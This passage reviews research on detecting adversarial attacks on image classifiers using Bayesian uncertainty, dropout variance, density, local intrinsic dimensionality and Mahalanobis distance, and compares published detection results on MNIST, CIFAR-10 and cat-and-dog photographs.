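Gal and Smith illustrate this with the two concentric spheres. A network that treats all rotations of a point alike needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point correctly, so it makes no errors on the manifold. An ideal Bayesian network without this built-in symmetry would still make no confident errors, but it would be uncertain on almost all of both spheres.

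For photographs, nobody can list all the changes that preserve the class. If the network were invariant to none of them, and each ball had a radius of 1.74, the length of the longest perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, the network would reject nearly all new CIFAR-10 photographs. These are typically 9.9 from the nearest training image. Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that an ideal network exists. They argue that real networks must have learned many of the right invariances, because their predictions on new test images are accurate and fairly certain.

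### Near-exact inference on synthetic digits

Gal and Smith tested the idea on a set of digit images whose probability density they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder that encodes each MNIST digit as two numbers, placed a small normal distribution around the code of every 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 codes drawn from these distributions into images. They sampled the weights of a small convolutional network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes close to exact Bayesian inference but is too slow for large networks.

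On a regular grid of codes, mutual information was high where the density was low. However, the decoder produced every image on the grid, so the correlation was measured only along the decoder's two-dimensional surface. Most adversarial perturbations move images off that surface.

An attack on the pixels is a more direct test. Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method, which had won a competition for attacks in 2017, and compared it with random noise of the same maximum size:

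| | Bayesian network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by attack, size 0.1 | 14% | 52% |
| Answers changed by noise, size 0.1 | 10% | 3% |
| Answers changed by attack, size 0.2 | 32% | 97% |
| Answers changed by noise, size 0.2 | 23% | 3% |
| Predictive entropy under attack, size 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Predictive entropy under noise, size 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

The attack did only slightly more damage to the Bayesian network than noise did. The gap is small partly because the Bayesian network is more sensitive to noise, which changed 23 percent of its answers, compared with 3 percent for the ordinary network. The Bayesian network's entropy was also nearly the same under attack as under noise, so a threshold low enough to flag most of the attacked digits would probably flag many noisy ones too.

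### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal ran their larger test on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer, and added dropout just before the new one. Each prediction averages 20 passes with different units switched off. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of unaltered and noisy ones. The table gives AUC at a budget of 5, apparently out of 255:

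| Attack | Answers changed | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient (one step) | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Basic iterative | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

An AUC of 0.07 means that an attacked photograph had higher entropy than an ordinary one in only 7 percent of comparisons. Smith and Gal explain that an attack raises the probability of the wrong class, which lowers the entropy, and that many ordinary photographs were ambiguous to the network, so their entropy was high. A detector that looks for high entropy will therefore flag ambiguous, unaltered photographs of animals and accept the attacked ones.

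Mutual information did better, but it was no better than chance on the one-step attacks that succeeded. It also did not behave like a measure of distance from the data. Doubling the one-step attack's budget to 10 doubles the perturbation, except in pixels already at the end of their range, because the attack always uses its whole budget. With such a measure, the larger perturbations should have been easier to detect, but the AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.53.

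In Smith and Gal's table, the basic iterative method changed 90 percent of a network's answers with dropout on and 76 percent with it off, which is evidence against their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. They report that dropout also lowered this network's accuracy, which is unusual and may have made the network easier to fool.

### The limit on mutual information

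Mutual information is what remains of the predictive entropy after subtracting the average entropy of the individual models. Entropy is never negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. The two are equal only if every sampled model is completely certain of its own answer. With two classes, the confidence of the averaged prediction therefore sets a ceiling on mutual information:

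| Confidence | Highest possible mutual information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits |

An attack designed only to produce a confident wrong answer also lowers mutual information, but not necessarily below the level of ordinary images. Mutual information can therefore detect attacks better than chance even when entropy does far worse than chance. Suppose all the sampled models give an ambiguous photograph 70 percent for cat, so that its entropy is 0.88 bits and its mutual information is zero. If half the models give an attacked photograph 99 percent for dog and the other half give it 91 percent, its entropy is only 0.29 bits, but its mutual information is 0.03 bits. The attacked photograph then ranks below the ambiguous one by entropy but slightly above it by mutual information.

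One could also reverse the entropy detector to flag photographs with unusually low entropy. Its AUC on the basic iterative attack would be 0.93, far higher than mutual information's. But it would reject the photographs that the network recognises most clearly and miss attacks that stop as soon as the network's answer changes.

### Confident holes far from the data

Dropout also leaves some regions with too little uncertainty. Smith and Gal decoded points from an autoencoder's two-dimensional latent space into images and used mutual information to measure a digit classifier's uncertainty on each one. The uncertainty was sensible near the training digits, but farther away they found what they call holes, regions where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. The network classified one meaningless pattern as a 2, for example.

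Gal and Smith compared the same kind of dropout map with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two estimates of mutual information were correlated overall, but in the holes the dropout estimate was zero and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate was not. They attribute this to dropout covering only one group of similar networks that fit the data, when many other networks fit equally well and would disagree in those regions.

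Training several dropout networks from different starting weights and pooling their predictions filled some of the holes. It also helped detect attacks on images of cats and dogs. With a different network design, pooling five dropout networks raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.77.

Smith and Gal suggest that holes may explain why dropout networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is plausible but unproven, because the holes on the map contain fooling images far from the data, while an adversarial example is close to a real image. The map also shows only images the decoder can produce, which leaves out nearly all the directions an attack can use.

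### Density and dropout variance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, state outright that they assume adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They distinguish cases by where an attacked image ends up. If it has left its own class but is still far from the class that the network predicts, its density among images of the predicted class should be low. They estimate that density from the features φ in the network's last hidden layer:

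K(x) = the sum of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over training images xᵢ of the predicted class.

An attacked image may instead end up very close to the predicted class, where density does not help detect it. For those cases, Feinman and colleagues measure how much the network's output varies over 50 passes with dropout. A simple classifier, trained on ordinary, noisy and attacked images, combines the two measures.

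Over all attacks together, the AUC was 0.93 for MNIST, 0.86 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for house numbers. The results for two versions of the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 show how the measures complement each other. One version stops as soon as the answer changes, and the other continues for a fixed number of steps:

| | Stops at the boundary | Continues past it |
|---|---|---|
| Average perturbation length | 0.48 | 2.14 |
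| Uncertainty higher than for the original image | 83.4% | 4.0% |
| Density lower than for the original image | 76.4% | 98.8% |
| AUC of the combined detector | 0.81 | 0.95 |

When an attack moves an image just past the decision boundary, the dropout passes give different predictions. If the attack pushes the image further, nearly all the passes predict the same wrong class, and uncertainty falls below its level for the original image in almost every case. Density estimates still detect the attack, because the image's features now lie in a region where images of the predicted class are rare.

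The scores don't follow the length of the perturbation either. The one-step attack moved images by 2.74 on average, almost six times as far as the attack that stops at the boundary, but it was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.72. For four of the five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was longer than a budget of 8/255 allows, so the tests mostly used larger changes than today's standard evaluations do.

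### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, point out that two images can have the same density and the same average distance to their neighbours but differ in how those distances are spread. They measure the spread with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a version of the nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension for a single image. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest ordinary images, in increasing order, the estimate is

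LID = −k / [ln(r₁/r_k) + … + ln(r_k/r_k)].

Neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give an LID estimate of 3.5. If the image moves a distance of 1 off the surface that contains its neighbours, at a right angle to it, the distances become 1.12, 1.22, 1.35 and 1.41. These are closer to each other in relative terms, so the estimate rises to 9.3. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high LID for this reason, and also because their neighbours are likely to come from more than one class.

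The effect depends on how far the image moves compared with the distance to its neighbours. If the example is scaled so that the nearest neighbour is 9.9 away, as for a new CIFAR-10 photograph, moving the image by 1.74 raises the estimate by only about 1.5 percent. Pixel distances should therefore be almost useless for detecting attacked images, and an experiment by Ma and colleagues on CIFAR-10 supports this. They calculated LID separately at each layer of the network, and attacked images began to stand out only in the last few layers, most clearly in the final output. The detector mainly picks up the network's response to the perturbation, not the image's departure from the manifold in pixel space.

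On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer had an AUC of 0.82 for the one-step attack, 0.998 for the iterative attack that continues past the decision boundary, and 0.99 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. It did better than density and dropout uncertainty, used separately or together, on all five attacks and all three datasets.

The same experiments show that dropout uncertainty alone is an unreliable way to detect attacks. A detector that used only this measure scored 0.97 against the iterative attack that continues past the boundary when the detector was trained on that attack. A detector trained on the one-step attack scored 0.03 against the same iterative attack. One detector had apparently learned that attacks have unusually low uncertainty, and the other that they have unusually high uncertainty, but each pattern holds for only some attacks.

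Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, extended the LID tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied how confidently the network misclassified the adversarial examples, and also tried examples made using a different network. They report that LID was ineffective on examples made using a different network, and conclude that it characterises adversarial examples only to a limited extent.

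### Mahalanobis distance

The detector in Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, is meant for foreign images as well as attacked ones. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with its own mean μ_c but a covariance Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

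the smallest value of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) over the classes c.

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, and 100 where it is 0.01. Euclidean distance would be the same in both cases. If the off-manifold account is right, adversarial examples involve small movements in directions that ordinary images hardly use. Mahalanobis distance is better suited to detecting these movements, as long as the network's features preserve them.

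Lee and colleagues calculate the score at several depths in the network and train a simple classifier to weight them. Before scoring an image, they also nudge its pixels in the direction that brings it closer to the nearest class, which they found makes foreign images easier to separate. The table compares AUC on CIFAR-10 for the three approaches, with the versions of the iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks that each team used:

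| Detector | Tested by | One-step attack | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout variance | Feinman and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LID | Ma and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Lee and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.96 |

The two rows for LID differ from each other as much as rows for different detectors do. Ma and colleagues found the one-step attack the hardest of the three to detect, while Lee and colleagues found it the easiest. Their networks and attack settings differed, so a detector's score in one paper is weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

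Mahalanobis distance was less effective at detecting the small perturbations of DeepFool. The AUC was 0.92 when the detector had trained on DeepFool and 0.78 when it had trained only on the one-step attack. A detector that combined density with the network's confidence did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. After training on the one-step attack, it had an AUC of 0.16 on the basic iterative method. This is again below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

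The highest scores all come from detectors trained on examples of attacks. Such a detector can succeed by learning any regular trace that an attack leaves in the network, so these scores are weaker evidence for the off-manifold account than they appear. Such scores also fell sharply when attacks took the detector into account, even for LID, which Ma and colleagues had reported to be unaffected.

### Networks trained to be uncertain

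Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, explicitly train a network to be uncertain on unfamiliar images. Their network gives each class c a positive number α_c and predicts the class with probability α_c divided by the sum of these numbers. A larger sum means a more familiar input. With two classes, the values 100 and 100 describe a familiar but ambiguous image, and 1 and 1 describe an unfamiliar one, though both give a 50-50 prediction. Training requires a second set of images to represent all unfamiliar inputs, such as CIFAR-100 for a network that classifies CIFAR-10.

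They argue that this makes an attack harder, because it must change the predicted class while keeping the total high. They also object to reporting detection scores separately from attack success. Their measure, the joint success rate, counts an attack only if it changes the answer and escapes detection. A network therefore scores better when attacks on it usually fail, which an ordinary AUC doesn't take into account.

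Malinin and Gales report that their networks clearly outperformed dropout, and that even attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector rarely succeeded. The second image set, which consists of photographs of other subjects, is a likely weakness. Training on noise made Hein and colleagues' networks uncertain about noise but not about CIFAR-100 photographs. Similarly, training on photographs of other subjects may not make a network uncertain about slightly altered images of the subjects it is meant to recognize.

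### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked image correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to refuse. Suppose a classifier can reject inputs, and that it correctly assigns an image x to class y. Suppose also that, for every image within a distance ε of x, it either answers y or rejects.

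Suppose a classifier accepts a clean image x with true label y, and either rejects each image within ε of x or labels it y. We can use it to build a second classifier that correctly labels attacked versions of x, without rejecting them, for perturbations of up to ε/2. Given an input z, the second classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the first classifier accepts, and outputs the first classifier's label for that image. If z is within ε/2 of x, the search always succeeds, because x itself is in range and the first classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, by the triangle inequality, so its label must be y.

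The search is too slow to be practical in 3,072 dimensions, so the result doesn't provide a usable defence, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector works in this sense for 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 16/255, then a slow classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 must exist. The best entry on RobustBench has 73.71 percent. Tramèr applied this check to 13 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

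This doesn't prove the claims false, because a very slow robust classifier might exist. But a detector's designers rarely mean to claim such a breakthrough. A simpler explanation is that an AUC measures performance only on the attacks the designers tried, while the reduction concerns every perturbation within the budget.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands perturbations of up to ε/2 can detect perturbations of up to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. Detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and the factor of two. If Gal and Smith's ideal network accepted nearly all new photographs and confidently misclassified nothing near them, the search would likewise turn it into a classifier that was robust on nearly all of them.

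### Bayesian networks under attack

Some researchers have claimed that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without a detector. Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that the off-manifold account predicts this. If the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, they don't determine the network's gradient in directions that lead off it. Networks that fit the data equally well then have gradients pointing in all of these directions, and averaging over the networks cancels them out. In the limit of very wide networks and plentiful data, the average gradient has no off-manifold component for an attack to follow.

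Suppose each of the 3,071 untrained weights in the linear example is 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Averaging 100 such classifiers shrinks those weights to a typical size of 0.01 and raises the distance to the boundary from 0.34 to 0.96. That is close to the 1.0 that an attacker confined to the manifold would need.

Feng and colleagues rejected this claim in 2024. They attacked Bayesian networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and several approximate methods, and found all of them highly vulnerable, both as classifiers and when their uncertainty was used to detect adversarial examples. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had reported robustness. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result matters most because it shows that the failure is not limited to crude approximations such as dropout.

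One possible reason averaging isn't enough is that it cancels slopes that differ at random from network to network, but not slopes that every network learns from the same data. The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that attacks at the usual budget mostly exploit these shared slopes.

### Distance-aware models and the shape of the data

In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) compared six approaches: the distance-aware methods SNGP and DUQ, an ensemble, dropout, a Bayesian network, and SWAG, which samples weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the later stages of training. To attack each target network without using its weights, they trained an ordinary network to imitate it, attacked the imitation, and tried the resulting images on the target.

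On MNIST, they adjusted each attack until it fooled the imitation about equally often. The perturbations therefore had very different lengths:

| Method | Accuracy under attack | Average perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| Bayesian network | 90.2% | 2.7 |
| Ensemble | 85.9% | 10.9 |
| SNGP | 85.5% | 4.2 |
| DUQ | 43.5% | 8.7 |
| SWAG | 37.8% | 12.4 |

Distance awareness doesn't explain the ranking, since SNGP and DUQ are both designed to be distance-aware but are far apart in it. The ensemble, which isn't designed to be distance-aware, has the most impressive result, because its accuracy was about the same as SNGP's under perturbations more than twice as large. All the figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because an attack on an imitation of a network is usually weaker than one on the network itself.

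Penrod and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to the shape of the data. On two interlocking moons, which fill the plane they lie in, all six methods had similarly low accuracy under attack, between 31 and 40 percent. They then placed clusters along a straight line in a plane, so that the data had one off-manifold direction. The ensemble members' boundaries crossed the line at many angles. A point pushed off the line crossed some of these boundaries but not others, so the members disagreed, which raised the ensemble's uncertainty, but the ensemble often still gave the right answer. DUQ has only one boundary and lacked this protection.

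When the perturbations ran along the line, all six methods did about equally badly. This result is hard to interpret because the "attack" shifted points along the line by a set distance plus some noise. A large enough shift puts a point in a cluster of another class, where the model's new prediction is correct.

Penrod and colleagues conclude from these experiments that uncertainty can generally be used to detect both foreign and adversarial inputs when data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, which they assume is true of natural images. They tested this on only one set of real images, handwritten digits. On photographs of cats and dogs, the highest AUC that Smith and Gal got for any attack was 0.73.
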